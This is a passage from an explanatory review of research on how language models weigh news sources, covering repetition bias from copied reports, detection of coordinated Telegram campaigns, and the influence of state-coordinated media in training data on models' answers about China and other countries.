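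This makes the method less promising for news. A post such as "the refinery is running normally" has no call to action, and neither did 63% of the messages in the later sample. The labels also depend on web links, which 80.9% of the 9.37 million messages lacked, so Wang and colleagues could not test the system on the most common kind of message. Where there is a link, the label describes the linked website rather than the message, so a channel that links to a false story to debunk it would count as high-risk.

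### What a model can use when the operator is unknown

Bayes' rule shows how much a model loses by not knowing who runs a channel. Suppose a channel posts that an explosion has shut the refinery. The operator could be a local resident, who would post this 60% of the time if it were true and 5% of the time if it were false. That is a likelihood ratio of 12. The operator could also be a propagandist, who would post it 60% of the time either way, a ratio of 1. If the two are equally likely, the combined ratio is

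0.60 ÷ (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.60) = 0.60 ÷ 0.325 ≈ 1.8

Strong evidence becomes weak evidence because the operator might be a propagandist. If the model became 90% confident that the operator was the resident, the ratio would rise to about 5.7.

Models don't use follower counts consistently when judging credibility. When Khan and colleagues replaced outlets' names with numbers of followers, some models preferred sources with more followers and others preferred those with fewer. GPT-4.1 mini seemed to favour smaller followings when asked directly and larger ones when choosing between articles. Models also responded differently to an outlet's age depending on whether the prompt gave the year it was founded or the number of years since.

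A record of earlier posts that proved true or false would be more useful. Zhang and colleagues found that some recent models, including GPT-6 Sol, follow such records closely when the prompt supplies them. Someone still has to check the old posts, which need to be on similar subjects. A propagandist could build a good record on minor incidents and then exploit it on an important one. The model can also look for details that other sources could confirm.

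### The missing comparison

None of these experiments made a model choose between a state outlet, a wire service and an anonymous channel that reported the same event differently. *DRNOISE* came closest by varying the source of a false answer, but it used only one such source at a time and only in business records.

A direct test would need to separate the effect of being a wire service from that of state control. Four real outlets would allow this:

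| | Wire service | Broadcaster |
|---|---|---|
| Government controls coverage | Xinhua | RT |
| Editorially independent | Yonhap | BBC |

Reuters could represent private wire services, and an invented Telegram handle could serve as the anonymous channel. For each event, researchers would write three conflicting reports of equal length and detail, then attribute one to a state outlet, one to Reuters and one to the anonymous channel. The names can be assigned in six ways and the reports can appear in six orders, which makes 36 prompts. Six more prompts without names would provide a baseline. The events should be recent enough that the model hasn't learned the outcome in training, but old enough for researchers to know what happened.

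The reports should also vary in whether they favor the government that runs the state outlet. A model that simply distrusts Chinese state media would discount Xinhua's admission of an embarrassing accident as heavily as its denial of one.

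## Can models tell coordinated reports from independent confirmation?

Suppose two Telegram posts say that an explosion has shut a refinery, and each favours that claim with a likelihood ratio of 3. An official report says that the refinery is running normally, and favours this with a ratio of 5. If the posts are independent and the prior odds are even, the odds that the refinery has shut are

1 × 3 × 3 ÷ 5 = 1.8

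which is a probability of 64%. If one post's author copied the other, the copy adds nothing, because it would have followed the first post whether or not the refinery had shut. Its ratio is 1, and the odds become

1 × 3 × 1 ÷ 5 = 0.6

or a probability of 37.5%. A model that mistakes the copy for confirmation will conclude that the refinery has probably shut, when the evidence points the other way.

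Most copying in the news is innocent. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, compared 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 and linked 18.9% of them to a near-identical article at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the full collection and so left out many articles' matches. In the 150 linked pairs they labelled, the most common reasons were a shared wire story (52 pairs) and a shared owner (40). In coordinated inauthentic reporting, one hidden actor deceives readers by producing or directing reports that appear to come from independent outlets. Innocent and deceptive copies both add no independent confirmation, and the same is true of what intelligence analysts call circular reporting.

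Many reports are neither copies nor fully independent. For example, two reporters might interview the same refinery spokesman, and each could mishear him separately. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculated how strong the evidence from such reports is when each is right 65% of the time, in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*. The table shows their results for three agreeing reports from one source. The correlation measures how far the reports tend to be right or wrong together, and the last column assumes even prior odds.

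| Correlation between reports | Worth, in independent reports | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 3.00 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% |
| 1 (copies) | 1.00 | 65% |

Even a correlation of 0.3 removes about two-thirds of what the second and third reports would have added.

### Repeated text or more sources?

Schuster and colleagues tested whether models make this kind of mistake. They set a government source, which most models had preferred, against social media users, and gave the users' side extra support in three ways. The shift is the average change in source preference across the 13 models, compared with a prompt that shows one table from each side.

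| Support for the social media version | Average shift (points) |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with a separate, identical table | 33.9 |
| Two users, both named above a single table | 6.2 |
| One user, whose table appears twice | 30.0 |

Schuster and colleagues found that models responded to how often a table appeared rather than how many sources it had. All 13 models preferred the government's version when the social media table appeared once, even if it named two users. They switched to the social media version when its table appeared twice, even if both copies came from the same user. Most models also preferred an unsourced table shown twice to a sourced table shown once. This repetition bias gives an advantage to anyone who publishes one story on many websites, as the pro-Russian Pravda network does.

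Repeating a table adds both text and a document, and either could cause the shift. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, separated the two by presenting the same 160 words from one source as either one record or four, without repeating a sentence. Splitting the text raised the probability of the answer it supported by 10 to 33 points in four small models. So the number of documents matters even when no text repeats, and a search system that cuts a long article into four passages may give that article extra influence.

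The names of the outlets can matter too. Metales and colleagues showed four models false claims about invented people, with reports from invented newspapers, and asked whether each claim was true. The models had no other information, and when they saw no report, they accepted almost none of the claims. The table gives the percentage of false claims they accepted.

| Reports shown | Llama 3.2 3B | Phi-4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
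|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6 | 21 | 93 | 64 |
| Three copies from one outlet | 0 | 62 | 100 | 61 |
| Three copies from three outlets | 71 | 90 | 100 | 76 |
| Three wordings from three outlets | 34 | 97 | 100 | 100 |

Llama and Phi-4 clearly treated copies of a report as further evidence, which was a failure of judgment. Accepting a lie was not in itself a failure, because the models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro also accepted more claims after seeing copies, but the rise was not statistically significant. The effect persisted when the models could answer "Unsure". Phi-4 was unsure about 68% of the claims after one report, but called 96% of the claims true after three copies.

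Schuster and colleagues found that repeating one source's table was enough to sway Llama 3.2 3B, but in Metales and colleagues' study, three copies from one outlet had no effect on it. The difference in tasks might explain this. Schuster and colleagues made the model choose between two versions, so a small influence could decide its answer, while Metales and colleagues let it reject a claim that no one had contradicted. Repeated text seems sufficient to decide a close choice, but it may take several outlet names to make some models believe an unsupported claim.

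Ten copies persuaded Llama and Phi-4 less often than three did. Phi-4 accepted 90% of the claims when the three identical reports carried the invented names, but only 55% when they carried the names of Reuters, the Associated Press and the BBC. Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate fell from 76% to 50%. Identical text from three rival organisations may have looked suspicious. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave more weight to reports when their wording differed, which is sensible if people wrote them separately but easy to exploit with software that rewords text.

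Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, found that paraphrases of one document can be more persuasive than separate documents. The experiment used controversial yes-or-no questions and up to ten documents that all opposed the model's initial answer. The documents were either distinct or paraphrases of a single document. The paraphrases changed the answer more often in all four models, by 6 to 12 percentage points. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, changed its answer 69.8% of the time with paraphrases and 62.9% of the time with distinct documents.

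One possible reason is that the paraphrases, which a language model wrote, were clearer than the web pages they replaced. The advantage also shrank when the model began with one document on each side, and in that setup Llama 3.1 70B gave more weight to distinct documents. Asking the models to reason step by step changed their average probability by less than one percentage point.

### Telling a model not to count copies

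The easiest remedy is to instruct the model. Schuster and colleagues told the models to identify the sources behind each answer and assess their credibility, adding that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." This instruction weakened the repetition bias in every family of models, but only Llama 3.1 70B, the largest Llama model, returned to the source ranking it had shown without repetition.

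Metales and colleagues told the models directly, in a note, that all the reports were reprints of one wire story. Llama 3.2 and Phi-4 accepted about as many false claims as before. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from accepting 76% of them to accepting none, but it also rejected the true claims. This was an overcorrection, because three reprints of a story provide as much evidence as the original, and the same model had accepted 64% of claims based on one report. The note seems to have worked as a warning, since a false note calling the copies independent didn't significantly raise acceptance in any of the four models.

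Newer models can handle dependent reports much better when the prompt describes the dependence in numbers. Shao and colleagues gave four closed models six reports from two sources, along with each report's reliability and the correlation between reports from the same source. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001 of the exact Bayesian probability in nearly every case. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, counted three copies as 2.9 independent reports. Two open-weight models counted them as 3.4 and 5.5, so they were more confident than even three independent reports would justify.

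Shao and colleagues also tested an instruction to count each source only once. It made Haiku more accurate when the reports were copies, but less accurate when they were independent, for example when three reporters at the same agency had made separate enquiries. With independent reports, it harmed Opus and Sol more than Haiku, because they had been right without the instruction and followed it perfectly. Their mean squared error rose by 0.044, equivalent to a typical error of about 21 percentage points.

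When the prompt gave the correlation only as one of four verbal levels and also withheld other parameters, Opus matched the exact answer in 319 of 998 cases and Sol in 435. The rest shouldn't count as mistakes, because the models didn't have the figures needed for an exact answer. But news pages don't state correlations either, so a chatbot reading them would usually get verbal hints at most.

*Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar problem in medicine. The paper distinguishes recognising that several publications describe the same clinical trial from counting that trial only once when judging a medical claim. It finds that models give too much weight to publications from the same trial, so a model that recognises their shared origin may still count the trial more than once.

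### Training a model to ignore repetition

Schuster and colleagues also tried to remove the bias through further training, using Gemma 3 4B. Their method makes a model imitate its own behaviour from before the repetition:

1. They wrote 1,500 prompts with two conflicting tables from newspapers and named people.
2. They made a second version of each prompt, in which one of the tables appeared twice.
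3. They kept an unchanged copy of the model, the teacher, and recorded its answer probabilities for the prompts without repetition.
4. They trained a second copy, the student, to give those same probabilities for both versions. Only a small set of added parameters changed.
5. They trained the student for another 200 steps on the prompts without repetition, to preserve its original source preferences.

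Training reduces a quantity called the loss, which here is

loss = 0.2 × D(teacher ‖ student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher ‖ student with repetition)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. Suppose the teacher gives the newspaper's answer a probability of 0.60, and the student gives it 0.30 after seeing the other table twice. Then D = 0.60 × ln(0.60 ÷ 0.30) + 0.40 × ln(0.40 ÷ 0.70) ≈ 0.19. Training adjusts the student to reduce D, which moves the probability it gives the newspaper's answer back towards 0.60.

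The researchers then tested the student on 361 new entities and on government and social media sources, which it had not seen in training. Before training, repeating an unattributed table moved the model 45.9 points away from a government source. After training, repetition moved it 9.6 points, a reduction of 79.2%. The model kept 72.5% of its normal preference for the government source, which fell from 29.6 points to 21.5. When the competing source was a social media user, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 points to 7.2.

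These results combine the training with a prompt that asked the model to consider credibility, so the training alone accounts for only part of the effect. Schuster and colleagues tested the method on one small model and one kind of task. The trained model also gave less weight to two different users with identical tables, although two independent witnesses who agree are better evidence than one. The method teaches a model to discount matching text, which is correct only when the text is copied, and the model still can't tell copies from independent confirmation.

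### Recognising a shared origin

Spotting a coordinated campaign is a different task from spotting a false article, because a coordinated story may be true and an honest reporter working alone may be wrong. To check an article, a reader compares its claims with other evidence. To find a shared author, the reader must compare articles with each other, and to find coordinated timing or forwarding, they need the accounts' posting histories. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) similarly distinguishes between judging accounts, content and campaigns.

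Software can find simple copies by comparing overlapping strings of words. In tests by Metales and colleagues, this method linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to the original article. It linked none of the 600 versions that three language models had reworded. The researchers therefore tried a measure that looks at the facts in a report:

novelty = names, numbers, dates and quotations found only in the later report ÷ all those in the later report

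If a later article contains ten such details and eight of them appear in the earlier one, its novelty is 0.2. Their software treats anything below 0.4 as a copy. This threshold caught 91% of the articles that Phi-4 had reworded, and 74% when Phi-4 was told to invent a few extra details. It wrongly flagged one of 100 pairs of independent reports. Simply comparing word frequencies separated reworded articles from independent ones about as well, so the novelty score isn't a clear advance on older methods.

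The measure did worse on real articles by human journalists. It caught only 11 of 63 pairs (17%) that drew on the same source, such as a press release. Journalists who rewrite a wire story usually add their own names and figures, which makes the article look independent.

Even a good detector can fail against many copies. If it misses each reworded copy 9% of the time and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one of ten copies escapes is

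1 − 0.91¹⁰ ≈ 61%

and the model then sees what looks like a second source. In practice the misses clustered, and at least one copy escaped in only three of 20 sets. When Metales and colleagues inserted claims into real articles and showed Phi-4 one report from each detected group, it accepted 14% of the reworded lies, down from 67%. It also accepted 2.4 points fewer true claims. Removing copies made almost no difference when two sources told the same lie without copying each other, because there was no copy to find.

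A language model can also read the pages and judge which ones share an origin. In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) examined 256 answers from Tencent's search assistant Yuanbao that had passed an automatic correctness check. In 33.2% of them, the answer cited several web addresses that all traced back to one origin, so the citations amounted to one piece of evidence.

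Zhao and colleagues then trained a small Qwen model to inspect an answer and its sources in steps, one of which is to check whether the sources are independent. The model chose the correct overall verdict from seven options in 83.9% of 1,160 test cases. That figure covers all the steps together, so the error rate for independence alone could be higher or lower. Language models also helped validate the test cases, and this may have excluded the cases that models find hardest.

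### Finding a campaign on Telegram

Researchers rarely know which real accounts are working together, which makes it hard to measure how well a detector works. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) avoided this problem by creating their own coordinated campaigns. They collected 1.07 million messages posted between March and August 2025 on 195 public Telegram channels, most of which cover Israel, Gaza, Iran and wider geopolitics. They then added 5 to 20 invented channels to the data, without posting anything to Telegram. Each invented channel published ten ordinary posts a day as cover, along with posts that pushed a fictional story.

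The table shows how well five signals separated the campaign channels from the real ones, measured by AUC (0.5 is no better than guessing).

| Signal | Easy campaign | AUC | Harder campaign | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Copied posts | 1.00 | Reworded posts | 0.36–0.53 |
| Same link | Shared link | 1.00 | No link | No better than guessing |
| Timing | Posts within five minutes | 0.95–0.97 | Posts spread over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |
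| Similar words | Story with distinctive names | 0.86–0.93 | Vague rumour | 0.74–0.80 |
| Similar meaning | Four campaign posts a day | 1.00 | One campaign post a day | 0.87–0.94 |

The first three signals fail against changes that take an operator almost no effort. Comparing the meaning of posts is much more robust. A small multilingual language model turns each post into a list of numbers, and posts with similar meanings get similar lists, even if one is in English and the other in Russian. This method found every campaign that posted four times a day, whether or not its channels wrote in the same language.

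The AUC of 0.94 for the quiet campaigns doesn't account for how few campaign channels there were, only ten among as many as 195 real ones. An analyst who looked at the ten most suspicious channels would have found an average of one campaign channel when the posts were paraphrases, and 0.3 when each channel retold the rumour in its own voice. A detector set to catch eight of the ten campaign channels would also have flagged 16.6% of the real channels, or up to 32, so about four in five alarms would have been false.

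The false alarms in that campaign were also unevenly spread. They affected about 30% of the channels that Antonakaki and Ioannidis class as alternative geopolitics, 27% of those aligned with Iran, 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones, though some of these groups are small. Channels that relay the same agencies or echo the same governments were most at risk. Some of the "false" alarms may have been correct, since no one knows which of the real channels were coordinating.

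The researchers built a simulation, also called TeleTwin, from the same data. A Qwen2.5 72B model played 100 of the channels, while 20 state-affiliated channels repeated their real messages. The simulation followed the daily rise and fall of posts about the conflict fairly well. Its correlation with the real figures was 0.86, compared with 0.64 for a simple statistical model. But it reacted far too weakly to the start of the war between Iran and Israel in June 2025, when real posting about the conflict rose more than tenfold and simulated posting only doubled.

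Every detector failed when the researchers put campaigns inside the simulation. Even the comparison of meaning, which had been perfect on loud campaigns in real data, reached an AUC of only about 0.6. The campaign channels published more cover posts than before, which diluted the signal, but the main cause was probably the similarity among the simulated channels. A single model wrote for all of them, so by the detector's own measure they resembled each other about 40 times as much as the real channels did. The failure is therefore weak evidence about Telegram in 2025, but it would matter more if language models came to write much of what ordinary channels publish.

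In the simulation, a campaign's story also spread through channels that didn't belong to the campaign. When these channels could see the campaign's posts, between 10 and 15 of them repeated the story in their own words, and the detector flagged several of those as members. When they couldn't see the posts, none repeated it. Channels that share a claim may therefore include some that the campaign persuaded as well as those coordinating it.

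Tests on known influence operations also give mixed results. In *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (2026), an established method that links accounts with similar behaviour had F1 scores ranging from 0.54 to 0.89. *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (2026), which covers 26 labelled datasets, explains that some group of accounts will almost always act alike, even without an operation, so finding such a group is weak evidence of one. Benchmarks can hide this problem. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* warns that comparing bots with randomly chosen users makes detectors look better than they are, and recommends comparing bots with real people who post just as often.

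These error rates come from specialised detectors that analyse large collections of posts, so they don't show how often a chatbot would notice a campaign while answering a question. *TeleTwin* and *Copies Are Not Confirmations* also leave out cloned news sites, which imitate a real outlet's name and design. A clone could publish original text on its own schedule, so neither copied wording nor synchronised posting would necessarily expose it.

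### What an agent can learn from a few pages

An agent answering a news question usually has much less to work with than these detectors, because each search returns only a short list of links. The detectors in *TeleTwin* had two weeks of posts from every channel. They scored each pair of channels by

coordination = matching posts ÷ √(posts by channel 1 × posts by channel 2)

Two channels with 40 matching posts score 0.8 if each published 50 posts, which is very suspicious, and 0.04 if each published 1,000, which is normal for channels covering the same war. An agent that has found one post from each channel doesn't know how many posts match or how many each channel published. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) makes the more general point that detecting coordination requires the structure of interactions as well as the text.

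A better model can't fully make up for the missing information. Liu and colleagues prove that if the same text could have arisen in different ways, no method that reads only the text can always work out which reports share an origin. For example, two articles might say that residents heard an explosion at the refinery. Two reporters may each have phoned a resident, or both may have rewritten one post. If the articles would read the same in both cases, a model can't tell from the text which happened.

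The pages often contain clues, though. Metales and colleagues list the ones that journalists use, such as agency credits, datelines, publication times, and errors or quotations that two articles share. A credit to Reuters at the foot of both articles is nearly conclusive evidence that they share a source. An agent could also search for the earliest version of a story or for the owners of the two outlets. But the *DRNOISE* experiment showed that agents can stop searching early once they find a direct answer.

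Where the clues run out, the agent can still allow for the possibility of copying. Suppose that each Telegram post would appear 60% of the time if the refinery had shut and 20% of the time if it had not, which gives the ratio of 3 used earlier. If there is a 50% chance that one author simply copied the other, the combined ratio for the two posts is

(0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.60²) ÷ (0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.20²) = 0.48 ÷ 0.12 = 4

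compared with 9 for independent posts and 3 for a certain copy. Set against the official report, this puts the probability that the refinery has shut at 44%. Even a 20% chance of copying lowers the ratio to about 5.7 and the probability from 64% to 53%. The agent doesn't have to prove that the posts are copies, but it does need a reasonable idea of how common copying is. For newspapers, 18.9% is a starting point. For Telegram, Antonakaki and Ioannidis could count the messages that channels openly forwarded, which made up 10.3% of their collection, but not the ones that channels copied without credit.

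## How does training data shape which sources models trust?

Training text can affect how a model treats the news in two ways. It can teach the model that an outlet is trustworthy, for example through articles that describe Reuters as reliable. It can also pass on an outlet's claims without the outlet's name, so that the model later repeats them as general knowledge. Only the first creates a prior about the outlet's credibility, so a model could absorb a newspaper's claims and still rate the newspaper as unreliable.

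In Bayes' rule, a model's trust in an outlet changes the likelihood ratio of the outlet's reports, while claims it absorbed in training change the prior odds. A model can therefore count the same source twice. Suppose a government has insisted for years that its refineries are safe, and training on those statements has raised a model's odds for the claim from 1:1 to 3:1. The model then reads a state media report that repeats the claim and gives it a likelihood ratio of 2, which raises the odds to 6:1, a probability of about 86%. If the government would have made the claim whether or not it was true, the report adds no evidence, and the odds should have stayed at 3:1, or 75%.

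Most of the evidence concerns claims that models absorb from their training text. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six studies of how government control of the media influences models through that text. Five are about China, where researchers can trace some newspaper articles to scripts from the central government. The sixth compares 37 other countries.

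### State text without its source

In the first study, Waight and colleagues searched a public training corpus for state-coordinated media, meaning news text that a government scripts or curates. The corpus was the Chinese part of CulturaX, which is built from Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. They compared it with two collections of state-coordinated text: 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had linked to central government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches its users Xi Jinping Thought.

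The comparison counted five-word sequences that two documents shared. If no sequence repeats within a document, the measure is

similarity = shared sequences ÷ √(sequences in document 1 × sequences in document 2)

Waight and colleagues counted an article and a web page as a match if they scored at least 0.2. An article with 400 sequences and a web page with 900 would score 0.2 if they shared 120. To check this threshold, two research assistants read pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 85.6% of the pairs involved copying, either from each other or from a common source, and the other judged that 94.8% did.

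About 3.1 million of the 189 million Chinese documents matched, or 1.64%. The rate was between 3.28% and 23.98% among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, while documents about football and the weather matched at close to the overall rate.

Waight and colleagues note that the 1.64% is about 41 times the share of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. This ratio overstates the difference, because it compares state text matched anywhere on the web with pages from a single site. When they searched for Wikipedia's text in the same way, 0.13% of documents matched and the ratio fell to about 12, which is still large for two collections of similar size.

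Only 12.2% of the matching documents came from a known Chinese government or news site. The ten sites with the most matches included a biotech company, a machinery manufacturer and a site for reading fiction. Training on these pages would expose a model to the government's wording with no sign of where it came from. Waight and colleagues call this laundering, and it resembles how people forget sources, as Hovland and Weiss described.

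The study suggests that state text is common enough in training data to matter, at least for Chinese politics. But the 1.64% includes any document that matched state text, not only propaganda articles. Most matching pages shared only some passages with a state article, and many were jumbles of unrelated content. Waight and colleagues think that the spread of standard official phrases explains more of the matches than reprinted scripts do. They also expect that they missed a good deal of state influence, because their two collections cover only some of the ways the Chinese government shapes the news.

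### Did commercial models train on it?

OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose their training text, so Waight and colleagues looked for signs of it in the models' output. They used statistical selection to find 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of state-coordinated media, and about as many that were typical of the rest of CulturaX. They gave five models the first ten words of each phrase and compared the continuation with the real ending:

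normalised edit distance = character changes needed ÷ length of the longer text

If the real ending had 20 characters and the model's version needed seven changes to match it, the distance would be 0.35, below the 0.4 cutoff for counting a phrase as memorised. The models (GPT-3.5 Instruct, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet) completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, at least as high a share as for the ordinary phrases.

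The state phrases should have been harder to guess than the ordinary ones, even though official slogans can seem predictable. One of the memorised phrases, for instance, runs from Xi Jinping Thought through the "Four Consciousnesses" and the "Four Confidences" to the "Two Upholds". Waight and colleagues measured how many different ways each phrase's opening continues in CulturaX. The corpus contained only one continuation for 44% of the ordinary phrases, compared with 6.5% of the state phrases. The ordinary phrases were often website boilerplate, such as notices that an article represents only its author's views.

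Waight and colleagues suggest that the models memorised the state phrases because they appear so often. The CulturaX counts don't fit this explanation well, because the openings of the state phrases appeared a median of 89 times there, compared with 3,469 times for those of the ordinary phrases. The commercial models may have seen the state phrases more often in other training text, or something besides repetition may have helped the models memorise them.

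A model could also have learned a slogan from a foreign newspaper that quoted it, so Waight and colleagues tested the models on three-sentence passages chosen at random from widely printed scripted articles. The models reproduced some of those too, which suggests the companies probably hadn't filtered all such text out of their training data. The test doesn't show whether the text changed what the models say about China.

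### Adding state text to a model

Waight and colleagues tested how training data changes a model's answers by training separate copies of Llama 2 13B, which had seen very little Chinese, on three kinds of Chinese text. Each copy was trained on up to 64,000 examples, then given the same brief, mostly English training in answering questions. GPT-4o then compared each copy's answers to 144 questions about China with those of a model that had not been trained on the Chinese text.

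The table shows what each type of text was for and summarises how the resulting model answered "Is China an autocracy?" in Chinese.

| Added text | Purpose | Answer after 64,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | Baseline | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government |
| Scripted news | Measures the effect of government scripts | No, China is a democracy |
| Unscripted news from state-controlled media, matched by topic, year and length | Separates scripts from other news on similar subjects | No, its system is a hybrid |
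| CulturaX pages with the state matches removed, matched by length | Separates state news from Chinese text in general | Yes, led by the Communist Party |

Training on any of the three kinds of text made the model's answers more favourable to the Chinese government, but scripted news had the strongest effect. After only 6,400 examples of scripted news, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. Some of the change therefore comes from training on more Chinese text, and some from training on Chinese news, but neither accounts for all of it.

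However, Waight and colleagues matched scripted and unscripted news loosely, using broad topics such as "business and finance", so the scripted articles could still have covered more flattering subjects within each topic. Individual answers also followed a less clear pattern than the results in the table. When asked whether China's local elections are fair, all four models said they are, at least to some extent. The copy trained on unscripted news added the most criticism, while the one trained on ordinary web pages wrongly described a multi-party system.

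The effect spread to other languages. It was strongest in traditional Chinese and Japanese and weaker in Korean, roughly in line with how many tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) each shares with simplified Chinese. English answers changed too, but less. This spread matters for the later studies, which use the difference between a model's answers in two languages as a sign of its training data in each.

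Waight and colleagues repeated the experiment with the newer Llama 3.1 8B and reached the same conclusions. They caution that the experiment shows a plausible mechanism and may not resemble how companies train models. Text used late in training tends to have more influence, and here the state text came after everything except the question-answering course. The proportions were also unrealistic, since one copy's extra training was entirely scripted news. The effect shrank when the question-answering course was in Chinese instead of English, so later training can offset some of what a model learned earlier.

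### The same question in Chinese and English

If commercial models have learned from Chinese state text in a similar way, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues preregistered this prediction and tested it on GPT-3.5. They asked each question in both languages, then translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare them in one language without knowing each answer's original language. On questions about China, an average of 75.3% of the assistants judged the answer originally in Chinese more favourable. On other questions the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

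The second figure rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that GPT-3.5 is just more positive in Chinese. The assistants tended to agree that the Chinese answer was more favourable to some of the other subjects and less favourable to the rest, but these differences cancelled out in that figure.

A larger comparison used models as judges and found the same pattern in four commercial models:

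| Model | Chinese answer more favourable to China |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 88.2% |

The more capable model in each company's pair showed the larger difference. Several models were also more favorable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese. This fits how Chinese state media cover those governments, but it could have other causes. The pattern did not appear for Britain or the United States.

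These questions, such as whether a named leader is a dictator, were rather pointed, so the fifth study used questions from real people. Waight and colleagues took 822 prompts that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, and another 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. Again, every model was more favourable in Chinese. Few people may encounter the problem on a given day, though. The researchers estimate that only about 1.7% of the Chinese conversations in WildChat began with a question or request about Chinese politics, and nearly half of those asked for a piece of writing, such as a school essay, rather than an answer.

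The gap between languages has several possible causes besides state-coordinated media. Chinese people who write online may hold more favourable views of their government than people who write in English, and censorship removes many of the critics. Developers may also have trained their models more thoroughly in English on how to answer political questions. Waight and colleagues reasonably count censorship as part of state control, but this comparison can't separate its effect from that of government-written text, and only the Llama experiment isolates the effect of the scripts.

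The comparison also does not show which answer is more accurate. English text has its own slants, and "more favourable" describes one answer only relative to the other. A Chinese answer could be fairer than the English one on one question and badly misleading on another.

### Thirty-seven other countries

In the last study, Waight and colleagues tested whether the pattern holds elsewhere. They chose 37 countries, such as Vietnam, Turkmenistan, Poland and Norway, that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language. In these languages, the country's own media probably supply much of the training text about its politics. The researchers asked four models 4,941 questions about the countries, their institutions and their leaders, in both the national language and English. They then compared the results with each country's score on the World Press Freedom Index,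 from the campaign group Reporters Without Borders.

In countries with less press freedom, models tended to give more favourable answers in the national language than in English. In countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were similar, or slightly more critical in the national language.

Several checks make this harder to dismiss:

- Questions about the United States and China in the same languages did not produce the same pattern, so these languages don't simply make models more positive about everything.
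- Using Spanish or Chinese instead of English as the point of comparison gave similar results, except for Claude 3 Sonnet with Chinese.
- Five other measures of media freedom and censorship gave broadly the same picture.

The finding is still a correlation across 37 countries, as Waight and colleagues acknowledge. Countries with little press freedom differ from the rest in other ways, including how safely ordinary people can criticise the government online. Some questions were also about opposition leaders, and a favourable answer about one of them isn't support for the government, but the results held when the researchers separated the types of question.

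Waight and colleagues concede that none of their six studies is conclusive alone, but argue that state control of the media best explains the results of all six. That seems right for China, where the studies cover each step from the training data to the model's answers. The case for the other countries is weaker, because nobody has matched their state media to training text in the same way or trained a model on it. The researchers expect the influence to be strongest when an institution publishes a lot, words its message consistently, and uses a language that is scarce in training data and spoken mostly in one country. A smaller test with national vaccine schedules suggests that health ministries can influence models in the same way, which few people would object to.

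Control over the developer can matter too. DeepSeek-R1, a model from a Chinese company, gave answers more favourable to China than GPT-4o's on 99% of the questions, in Chinese and in English. The two models differ in their training text, their later training and the laws their developers must follow, so we can't tell from this figure how much each difference contributed.

All the commercial models in the main audits date from 2024 or earlier. For publication, Waight and colleagues repeated the memorisation test, the Chinese and English comparison and the 37-country study with the newest models then available, and put the results on an interactive website. The percentages here come from the older models and could be too high or too low for current ones.

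### What web crawlers still collect

State media make up a small and shrinking part of English web text, but the mix of state outlets has changed greatly. WorldStateMedia, the dataset Li and colleagues used in their experiment on disputed territories, is also an audit of training data. They searched two widely used training corpora, FineWeb and FineWeb-2, for pages from state media websites and found 118 million articles from 136 countries in 114 languages.

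Outlets whose coverage a government controls accounted for 39% of English state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Over the same period, state media fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of all English pages. The last two rows show each group's share of the whole corpus, calculated by multiplying these figures.

| Share of English pages | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| State media, as a share of all pages | 0.36% | 0.19% |
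| Controlled outlets, as a share of state media pages | 39% | 93% |
| Controlled outlets, as a share of all pages | 0.14% | 0.18% |
| Independent outlets, as a share of all pages | 0.22% | 0.01% |

Controlled outlets' share of the whole corpus barely grew, while independent outlets nearly disappeared from it. The controlled share was higher in early 2017, at roughly 0.36% of all pages, when state media peaked at 0.6% of all pages and about 60% of that came from controlled outlets.

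The change came in two steps with different causes. In 2016, the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled while the number from independent outlets held steady. In 2024, the number from independent outlets fell to a fraction of what it had been, while the number from controlled outlets changed far less. Li and colleagues attribute the 2024 drop to publishers opting out of web crawlers, the programs that copy pages for collections like Common Crawl. A public broadcaster may block crawlers to stop AI companies from using its work without permission, but a government that wants its message to spread has less reason to block them. Waight and colleagues add that state outlets often don't charge readers for access.

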